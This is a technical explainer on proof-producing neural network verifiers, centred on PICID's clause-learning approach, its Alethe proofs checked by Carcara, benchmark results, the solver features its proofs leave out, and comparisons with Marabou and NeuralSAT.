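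The team also tested queries about neural activation patterns, which are lists of neurons that must be active or inactive. These queries suit the SAT solver because the negation of a pattern is a clause. For example, if a pattern requires the first ReLU to be active and the second inactive, its negation is ¬p1 ∨ p2. Clause learning did worse than a fully optimised Marabou on the simplest queries, which used only one pattern, but better on complex queries that combined patterns. When tighter input ranges made all the complex queries UNSAT, the optimised Marabou was fastest again. The team suspects that symbolic bound tightening, which the clause-learning version did not support, explains this.

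### Writing the proof in Alethe

An Alethe proof is a list of numbered steps. Each step contains a clause, the rule that justifies it, and any earlier steps the rule uses. PICID's proofs need steps for linear arithmetic, ReLUs and the SAT solver's reasoning.

The ReLU constraint becomes an if-then-else formula: if b ≥ 0, then f = b, otherwise f = 0. The condition is the phase variable, so p2 stands for b2 ≥ 0. The bounds for each phase follow from the formula.

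Each step that uses Alethe's la_generic rule for linear arithmetic states a clause and gives one multiplier per literal. To check the step, a program assumes that every literal is false, multiplies the resulting constraints by the multipliers, and confirms that the sum is a contradiction. Marabou's vectors don't fit this rule directly because they have multipliers only for rows, and the native checker works out which bounds to use. PICID therefore has to list the bounds and their multipliers explicitly.

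The missing multipliers are the coefficients in the combination of rows. Let w be a valid Farkas vector, and let wᵀ·A·V = c₁·v₁ + … + cₙ·vₙ. Then the following constraints contradict one another when multiplied as shown:

- each row j with wⱼ ≠ 0, multiplied by wⱼ
- u(vₖ) − vₖ ≥ 0 for each variable with cₖ > 0, multiplied by cₖ
- vₖ − l(vₖ) ≥ 0 for each variable with cₖ < 0, multiplied by −cₖ

The proof is the same as for the leaf test in the 2025 Imandra checker. If all the constraints held, the rows would add up to zero and the bounds would contribute zero or more, so the total couldn't be negative. But the variables cancel, so the total is U(w), which is negative because w is valid. So at least one constraint must be false, which is the step's clause.

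The multipliers for the both-active leaf are as follows.

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| row 1: x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | −2 |
| row 2: −2·f1 − b2 = 0 | 1 |
| row 4: f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 | 2 |
| x1 ≥ 2 | 2 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 2 |
| b2 ≥ 0 | 1 |
| a1 ≥ 0 | 2 |

The rows may have negative multipliers because they are equations. The sum is −2, so at least one of these seven constraints is false. Six of them are part of the query, and removing those from the clause leaves ¬p2, which means that b2 ≥ 0 is false.

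PICID computes these multipliers with an arbitrary-precision library, although the rest of its solver uses floating point. The Alethe step is also longer than the original vector. For ACAS Xu, the vector has 605 entries, while the step can include up to 605 rows and 910 bounds.

### Lemmas, resolution and holes

Marabou's native checker has a built-in list of ReLU rules. In an Alethe proof, PICID derives each rule's conclusion from the if-then-else formula instead, so the user no longer has to trust the list. In the running example, for instance, one of the native rules derives f2 ≤ 0 from a2 ≥ 2. In Alethe, the same argument takes a few steps of ordinary logic and arithmetic:

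1. A la_generic step proves a2 ≥ 2 from the rows and the input bounds.
2. If the second ReLU is active, f2 = b2, so a2 is 0.
3. Both can't be true, so the second ReLU is not active.
4. The formula's other branch gives f2 = 0, and therefore f2 ≤ 0.

This lemma relies on no phase choices. If the solver learns it first, the contradiction from row 3 needs none either, and the learned clause is empty. An empty clause can never be true, so the solver can conclude that the query is UNSAT without a search.

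PICID writes a lemma's proof only when the analysis of a clause shows that the clause needs the lemma. But it writes a clause's proof as soon as the solver learns the clause, so the proof file may contain clauses that the final contradiction doesn't use.

CaDiCaL supplies the rest of the proof in LRAT, a format that lists the earlier clauses used to derive each new one. PICID translates this part into Alethe resolution steps. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its negation, and combines their remaining literals into a new clause. Resolving p2 with ¬p2 gives the empty clause, which completes the example's proof.

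These steps also replace the native checker's test that case splits cover every possibility. For example, the earlier false proof for outputs in [0, 0.5] left out the leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. The other two leaves give the clauses p1 and ¬p2. Both hold in the missing case, so no valid resolution steps can derive the empty clause from them.

Marabou checks each vector before PICID writes it. If the check fails, PICID states the clause with Alethe's hole rule, which marks it as unproved. An external solver can then try to prove the clause, as cvc5 did for the failed leaves in 2022. A failed vector can't show which splits the contradiction needs, so the safe clause for a hole is one that rules out the full combination of splits on the path.

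### What Carcara adds

The team checked PICID's proofs with Carcara, an independent checker for Alethe proofs. Carcara uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't cause it to accept an invalid vector. A different group developed it, and it has users outside neural network verification who would be likely to notice bugs.

However, nobody has formally verified Carcara, so its users still have to trust its code. The Imandra checker from 2025 has a proof of correctness, but the proof doesn't cover ReLU lemmas. Alethe may eventually offer both verified checking and coverage of ReLU lemmas, because the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can also reconstruct Alethe proofs. The PICID paper cites the Isabelle/HOL work but uses only Carcara in its experiments.

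Carcara classifies a proof as valid, holey or invalid. In a holey proof, every step passes except the marked holes. An invalid proof has at least one failed step that the solver presented as correct.

### Joining the proofs of parallel workers

PICID can also divide a query into subqueries and solve them in parallel, with several workers taking subqueries from a queue. As with case splits, the original query is UNSAT only if every subquery is. Each subquery has its own CaDiCaL solver, which starts with assumptions such as fixed phases for two ReLUs.

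All the workers write to one proof file. The proof for each subquery ends with a clause that rules out its combination of assumptions. When all the workers have finished, one worker adds the steps that combine these clauses. If the assumptions fix the first two ReLUs, the four workers' proofs end in p1 ∨ p2, p1 ∨ ¬p2, ¬p1 ∨ p2 and ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2. Resolving the first two gives p1, resolving the other two gives ¬p1, and resolving p1 with ¬p1 gives the empty clause. This works only if all workers use the same variables for the same phases, so PICID preprocesses the query once, before dividing it.

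The workers don't share their clauses. A clause such as ¬p2 in the running example holds for the whole query, but each worker that needs it has to learn it and write a separate proof of it. The team suggests that sharing clauses along with their proofs could make the combined proof smaller.

### Results on four benchmarks

A 2026 draft that preceded the conference version compares PICID with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs. Three of the four benchmarks also appeared in the tests of proof minimization. The fourth, MNIST_FC, consists of classifiers for handwritten digits with 512 or 1,024 ReLUs. The ordinary versions used one core and the parallel version used 16. Each query had a memory limit of 32 GB and a time limit of 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC or 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. The times are averages in seconds over queries that all three versions solved.

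| Benchmark | Version | SAT | UNSAT | Solving time, UNSAT | Checking time | Valid / holey / invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | Marabou | 40 | 84 | 647 | 566 | 83 / 0 / 0 |
| | PICID | 41 | 98 | 256 | 173 | 97 / 1 / 0 |
| | PICID, parallel | 45 | 109 | 147 | 329 | 96 / 1 / 0 |
| CERSYVE (20) | Marabou | 10 | 8 | 253 | 272 | 5 / 3 / 0 |
| | PICID | 9 | 9 | 90 | 80 | 6 / 2 / 1 |
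| | PICID, parallel | 9 | 10 | 56 | 200 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| SafeNLP (1,080) | Marabou | 576 | 204 | 115 | 232 | 158 / 0 / 0 |
| | PICID | 626 | 249 | 19 | 50 | 203 / 0 / 0 |
| | PICID, parallel | 635 | 267 | 9 | 70 | 221 / 0 / 0 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | Marabou | 37 | 166 | 336 | 37 | 158 / 0 / 0 |
| | PICID | 30 | 212 | 58 | 9 | 204 / 0 / 0 |
| | PICID, parallel | 63 | 200 | 52 | 24 | 192 / 0 / 0 |

On one core, PICID answered UNSAT on 568 queries and Marabou on 462. PICID was 2.5 to 6 times faster on the UNSAT queries that all versions solved, and proof checking was three to five times faster. On SAT queries, PICID was over four times faster on CERSYVE but took almost twice as long on MNIST_FC, where it also found seven fewer counterexamples. A SAT query ends as soon as the solver finds a solution, so excluding other regions helps only if it leads the solver to a solution sooner.

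The parallel version used 16 times as many cores but was only 1.1 to 2.1 times faster than ordinary PICID on UNSAT queries. Its proofs also took longer to check, so solving and checking together took longer on all four benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, the combined time averaged about 477 seconds, compared with 429 for one core. The parallel version solved 11 more UNSAT queries there, but Carcara checked one fewer proof.

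In the conference version, the team found that Marabou took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on UNSAT queries when it wrote proofs in Alethe instead of its native format, depending on the benchmark. The upper figure is closer to 1.67 when calculated from the CERSYVE times.

The table doesn't support the team's claim in the draft that PICID produced valid proofs in more than 99.9% of cases. Carcara found 510 of the 514 checked proofs valid on one core and 516 of 520 for the parallel version, which is 99.2% in both cases. Some UNSAT answers have no proof to check because preprocessing settled them.

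Three of the four flawed one-core proofs were for CERSYVE, where both PICID and Marabou are numerically unstable. On one CERSYVE query, PICID reported UNSAT, but Marabou had found a counterexample. PICID's proof was holey, so a user who read Carcara's result would know that the answer was not fully proved. If all the other steps are correct, the counterexample must violate one of the unproved clauses, so the solver must have made its error in a region that one of the holes covers.

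PICID also produced invalid proofs for two queries that only it solved. These proofs passed its own test but failed Carcara's, possibly because PICID tests vectors in floating point before writing them, while Carcara recomputes everything exactly. The user learns from Carcara that the proof is wrong, but PICID gives no warning, unlike when it marks a hole.

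## Which solver features does the proof leave out, and at what cost?

When PICID can't prove a step, it marks a hole in the proof, so the user can see what is missing. Other gaps are unmarked. Marabou simplifies each query before the proof begins, and in proof mode it runs without some of its strongest methods because the proof format can't yet express their inferences.

Many solver features need no proof because they affect only the order of the search. These include restarts, VSIDS scores, and the rule for choosing the next ReLU to split. A checker accepts any split that covers every case. A feature needs proof only when the solver uses it to derive something, such as a new bound or the absence of solutions in some region. The table gives the status of the main features in Marabou's native proof mode, as its developers described it between 2022 and 2025, and in the 2026 conference version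 of PICID.

| Feature | Native proof mode | PICID |
|---|---|---|
| interval tightening from tableau rows | proved | proved |
| preprocessing | runs, but the proof starts after it | the same |
| symbolic bound propagation, other abstract interpretation | not supported | not used |
| external LP or MILP solvers | the published method needs Marabou's own tableau | relies on the same vectors |
| LeakyReLU and max pooling | proved | not supported, ReLU only |
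| sigmoid, tanh | not supported | not supported |
| "or" in the property | one query per alternative in the 2025 tests | one query per alternative |
| parallel solving | no combined proof | combined proof |

The native mode supports more activation functions than PICID, which covers only ReLU. In 2025, Isac and colleagues tested a network with 64 ReLU, 32 LeakyReLU and 16 max pooling neurons. *PICID* describes the extension to other piecewise-linear functions as straightforward. A LeakyReLU has two phases, so one true-or-false variable is enough. A max pooling neuron with four inputs needs a variable for each input and a clause requiring at least one of them to be the maximum. The proofs would also need Alethe steps for the new bound rules. The Imandra checker by Desmartin and colleagues also covers only ReLU.

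Many verifiers pass their linear programs to an external solver such as Gurobi. Marabou's proof method doesn't fit this arrangement directly, because it copies multipliers from the columns of its own tableau. An external LP solver could still be used if it returned a Farkas vector for every infeasible problem, since the checker doesn't depend on how the vector was found. A mixed-integer (MILP) solver, which can represent each ReLU phase as a 0-or-1 variable, is harder to include. It makes its own case splits and often adds inequalities to cut off fractional solutions, and each of those inequalities would need a proof.

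### Properties with several alternatives

A simplex query joins its constraints with "and", but negating many properties gives constraints joined with "or". Suppose we want to prove that y in the running example lies strictly between −1 and 0.25. A counterexample would have y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 0.25, and no single set of bounds describes both alternatives.

The usual remedy is to run two queries, one for each range of y. For y ≤ −1, the vector (0, 0, −1) gives −f2 + y, which is at most −1. For y ≥ 0.25, the earlier proofs still work because none of them uses the upper bound on y. The property holds only if both queries are UNSAT.

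Image classifiers need more queries. If an image shows a 7, a counterexample is a slightly changed image for which any of the other nine digits scores at least as high as the 7. The PICID team therefore split each MNIST_FC query into nine, so the benchmark's 540 queries represent 60 original ones. PICID returned UNSAT on 209 of the 540 on one core. This proves robustness for at most 23 of the 60 original queries, since each needs nine UNSAT answers.

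The nine proofs don't include the step that combines them. A user has to check, by hand or with a short script, that there is one proof for each digit and that all nine concern the same image and input region. Either way is easy. A solver could also include the combining step in the proof as a split with nine children, much like the split for max pooling, or in Alethe as a clause with nine alternatives.

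### Preprocessing

Before the search, Marabou's preprocessor turns the network and the property into rows, bounds and ReLU constraints. It can settle some queries by itself. The proof starts from the preprocessed query, so every bound in that query counts as given.

A wrong bound at this stage can make a false proof pass. Take again the query for outputs in [0, 0.5], which is SAT (x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 give b1 = 1 and y = 0). Now suppose a bug in the preprocessor gives b1 the upper bound 0.5. The vector (−1, 0, 0) then yields

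−x1 + x2 + b1 ≤ −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The largest value is negative, so the checker accepts this as a proof that the query is UNSAT, with no splits or lemmas. Exact arithmetic doesn't catch the wrong bound, because the calculation itself is correct. The checker's comparison at the root also misses it if it compares the proof with the preprocessed query, which contains the same bound.

Isac and colleagues also use the bound b1 ≤ 0.5 in their 2022 paper, where they restrict b1 to [−0.5, 0.5] in their version of this example. For the given inputs, b1 is never below 1, so this restriction alone makes their query UNSAT for any output range. They state the restriction as an assumption, so it doesn't undermine their argument. If a preprocessor introduced the same bound by mistake, the user would have no stated assumption to question.

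Rounding can cause the same problem even without a bug. The earlier query requires b1 ≤ 1, so a preprocessor that rounds the lower bound of b1 up to 1.0000001 would report UNSAT before the proof begins.

When preprocessing settles a query, there is no proof to check. This happened on 46 (19%) of the 246 SafeNLP queries that PICID reported as UNSAT on one core. Carcara found the other 200 proofs valid. Marabou with Alethe output also had 46 such answers on SafeNLP, and each tool had eight on MNIST_FC. The running example would also have no proof if the preprocessor passed intervals through the layers.

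Nearly a fifth of the UNSAT answers on SafeNLP came without a proof. These are probably among the easiest queries, and a second program could recheck many of them quickly. But a user who reads only that every proof on SafeNLP passed might not realize that some answers had none.

Some of the preprocessing that the proof leaves out looks easy to check. A preprocessor that tightens intervals uses the same two kinds of step as the search, so it could record the same kinds of vectors and lemmas. Alternatively, a small program with exact arithmetic could recompute the intervals from the original network and reject any preprocessed bound that is tighter than its own. In the example, it would get b1 ≤ 4 and reject b1 ≤ 0.5. It would also reject correct bounds that the solver found by a stronger method, so it suits only a preprocessor that uses intervals alone.

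Steps that change the structure of the query are harder to prove. If a preprocessor merges two equal variables, or removes a ReLU whose phase is fixed, the proof's rows no longer match the original network's rows, and the proof needs a translation between them. *PICID* notes that proofs for preprocessing have also been a challenge in SMT solving, and leaves them to future work.

### Why linear relaxations are harder to certify

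According to *PICID*, the verifier doesn't scale as well as the best tools because it uses no symbolic, incomplete methods. An incomplete method can prove some properties but may stop without an answer. Fast verifiers use these methods to close most of the search tree before they need to split.

They improve on intervals by tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs. For example, if a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons, g = ReLU(x) and h = ReLU(−x), its output z = g + h equals |x|, so z ≤ 1. Intervals bound g and h separately by 1, so they give only z ≤ 2.

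A symbolic method replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, called a linear relaxation. If b lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is

f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l).

For the two neurons, this gives g ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves z ≤ 1 without a split.

Marabou's proof format cannot express the upper line. Every ReLU rule in the format concludes that one variable is above or below some number, but the line compares f with an expression that contains b. A Farkas vector can't prove the line either, because the rows and bounds alone allow x = 0 with g = h = 1, while the relaxation limits g and h to at most 0.5 when x = 0.

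The line has a short mathematical proof. Multiplying by u − l turns the claim into u·(b − l) − f·(u − l) ≥ 0. In the active phase, f = b and the left side is −l·(u − b). In the inactive phase, f = 0 and the left side is u·(b − l). Both are at least 0 when b is between l and u.

The difficulty is the amount of extra material the proof needs. Each undecided neuron needs its own line, which depends on values of l and u that need their own proofs. A split can change l and u, and with them the line. A solver may also choose different lower lines for different subqueries to get the tightest result. The format would then need a new row for each line, or vectors with an extra multiplier for each line, and a checker that handles both. In 2025, Isac and colleagues described this integration as "inherently more complex" than their existing work and left it for the future.

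Leaving the lines out can add a lot of computation. Suppose a network has 20 inputs in [−1, 1], each feeding its own pair of neurons like g and h, and z is the sum of all 40 neurons. The true maximum of z is 20. Adding the 40 upper lines gives z ≤ 20, which refutes a query with z ≥ 30 at the root of the search tree, before any case splits.

Without the relaxation lines, the linear part allows every neuron to equal 1, which makes z = 40. Splitting on one ReLU fixes the other neuron in its pair but lowers this maximum by only 1. The bound rules can't finish the proof until the maximum is down to 30, so every leaf has at least ten splits above it and the tree has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A proof with relaxations would need one leaf and 40 lines.

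Relaxations would also make it possible to support smooth activations. A sigmoid has no linear pieces to split into, so a solver has to enclose its curve between lines. Checking such a line requires reasoning about the exponential function. PICID writes its queries in linear real arithmetic, which has no exponential, so a proof would need an additional rule with reliable upper and lower bounds on the curve. *PICID* lists support for incomplete methods first among its future work and says this should also allow nonlinear activation functions.

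### Proving a smaller network instead

A verifier can also save work by replacing the network with a smaller one that covers all its behaviour. In the running example, f1 always lies in [1, 4], so −2·f1 lies in [−8, −2]. A solver could delete the first neuron and let b2 take any value in [−8, −2]. The smaller network has a single ReLU, which is always inactive, so y = 0 and the query for [0.25, 0.5] is UNSAT. Every run of the original network corresponds to some run of the smaller one, so the original query is UNSAT too.

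Elboher and colleagues propose proofs for this kind of argument. Their proof has two parts, which a logical rule combines:

- a proof that if the abstract query is UNSAT, the original query is UNSAT;
- a proof that the abstract query is UNSAT.

Marabou can supply the proof for the abstract query. Rules written for CORA's abstraction method, which merges neurons with similar ranges, are used to prove the link to the original query. CORA removes a group of neurons from a layer, multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the result to the next layer as an interval in place of an ordinary bias.

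The checker goes through the layers one at a time and confirms that the remaining weights and biases are copies of the originals and that the new interval equals the product of the removed weights and ranges. It doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, and it could use exact arithmetic.

Marabou normally takes a single number as a bias, so the abstract query needs a small change to encode an interval. One option is to use two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. Another is to add an input variable that feeds the neuron directly and is bounded by the interval. In the running example, this would be a variable p in [−8, −2] with the row p − b2 = 0.

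An inconsistency in the paper's example illustrates why the link needs a proof. Three hidden neurons with ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] have outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so their combined contribution is [−0.55, −0.45]. The proof rules use this interval, but the paper's Marabou encoding of the query uses [−0.05, 0.45], which the paper gave earlier as the network's output range.

When all four inputs are 1, the original network returns 0.2, and the neurons that remain after merging contribute 0.7. Adding the correct interval gives outputs from 0.15 to 0.25, which include 0.2. Adding the wrong interval gives outputs from 0.65 to 1.15, which exclude 0.2, so an UNSAT answer for the abstract query would not prove that the original query is UNSAT. A checker that recomputed the product from the original weights would reject the wrong interval.

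If the abstraction is too coarse, the solver may find a counterexample that doesn't hold for the original network. The algorithm then refines the abstract network, making it larger and more precise, and tries again. In the worst case, the abstract network grows to nearly the size of the original, and the failed attempts add to the total time.

Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs, but their 2025 paper reports no implementation or measurements. Their rules cover merged neurons but not the relaxations that symbolic methods use, so the rules alone wouldn't let Marabou turn symbolic bound propagation back on. The two-part proof structure might still suit preprocessing, which also replaces one query with another and needs a proof that the original query is UNSAT if the new one is.

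### What a coarser proof gains and loses

NeuralSAT, another verifier that learns clauses, produces less detailed proofs so that it can keep its symbolic methods. Its checker calls a MILP solver repeatedly to confirm parts of the proof. For the running example, such a proof could list just the phases at each leaf, and the checker would solve each leaf again. PICID's proof includes the multipliers, so Carcara only has to add up rows and bounds.

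The PICID team compared the two on the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Times are in seconds, averaged over the queries that every tool in the comparison solved.

| | PICID, one core | PICID, 16 cores | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT answers | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| UNSAT answers | 95 | 110 | 135 |
| proofs that passed the check | 94 | 98 | 58 |
| proofs with a hole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| checks that ran out of time or memory | 0 | 11 | 22 |
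| UNSAT answers with no proof | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| solving time, UNSAT | 226 | 128 | 49 |
| checking time | 114 | 288 | 731 |

NeuralSAT answered all 180 queries, while PICID with 16 cores left 25 unanswered. NeuralSAT was also more than four times faster than PICID on one core. One argument for its approach is that the proof format puts few limits on the solver. NeuralSAT can use any method to close a leaf, because its checker solves the leaf again instead of following the solver's reasoning. A bug in the symbolic code can cause a wrong answer only if the MILP solver then misses the mistake.

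PICID gives users more checked answers than NeuralSAT. Carcara accepted 98 of PICID's 110 proofs, but only 58 proofs for NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT answers. Checking a NeuralSAT proof took about 15 times as long as solving the query, so solving and checking together averaged 779 seconds, compared with 340 for PICID on one core.

The checks also differ in strength because Carcara uses exact arithmetic, whereas the MILP solver uses floating point and can make the same sort of rounding error as the verifier. *PICID* reports that NeuralSAT's proofs need further elaboration before translation into a standard format.

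These figures come from PICID's developers and cover one benchmark, because technical problems kept the team from generating NeuralSAT proofs for the other three. The 22 unfinished checks might pass with more time or memory, and the 55 answers without proofs may partly reflect the same technical problems. So the comparison is good evidence that NeuralSAT solves more ACAS Xu queries and that its proofs are slow to check, but weaker evidence about how many of its answers a user could confirm with enough effort.

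A user could run NeuralSAT first, then run PICID only on the queries NeuralSAT reports as UNSAT. On ACAS Xu, 37 of the 135 UNSAT answers would still lack a proof that Carcara accepts.

Tools that are even more rigorous solve much less. In the PICID team's tests, cvc5, which can also produce proofs, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours. Rocq-NN-Roll, a 2026 verifier whose code was proved correct in the Rocq proof assistant, handles only networks with a few neurons.

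### The network in the proof and the network in use

Even a complete, exactly checked proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the program on an aircraft or a phone rounds after almost every operation. Isac and colleagues note that verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical implementation, and that modelling any particular implementation remains a challenge for the whole field.

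A small network shows how far the two can differ. It has one input x in [0, 5] and two hidden neurons:

- b1 = x + 100,000,000, and f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = f1 − 100,000,000, and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

Over the real numbers, y equals x, so a query for y ≥ 6 is UNSAT and has a valid proof. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so for x = 5 the deployed program rounds b1 up to 100,000,008 and returns y = 8. This violates the property even though the proof is correct.

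Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. The usual rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to a limit. The competition organisers saw the same effect in counterexamples, some of which violated a property on one machine but not on another.

An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. Suppose a separate analysis shows that the deployed network's output in the running example is always within 0.001 of the ideal network's output. The engineer then only needs to prove that the ideal network has no output in [0.249, 0.501]. The proof hardly changes, since the lemmas still give f2 ≤ 0 and the vector (0, 0, 1) gives f2 − y ≤ −0.249.

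The error bound of 0.001 needs a separate justification because no Farkas vector proves it. The bound depends on the number format, the order in which the program adds terms, and the hardware, so a change to any of these can invalidate it even if the proof stays the same.
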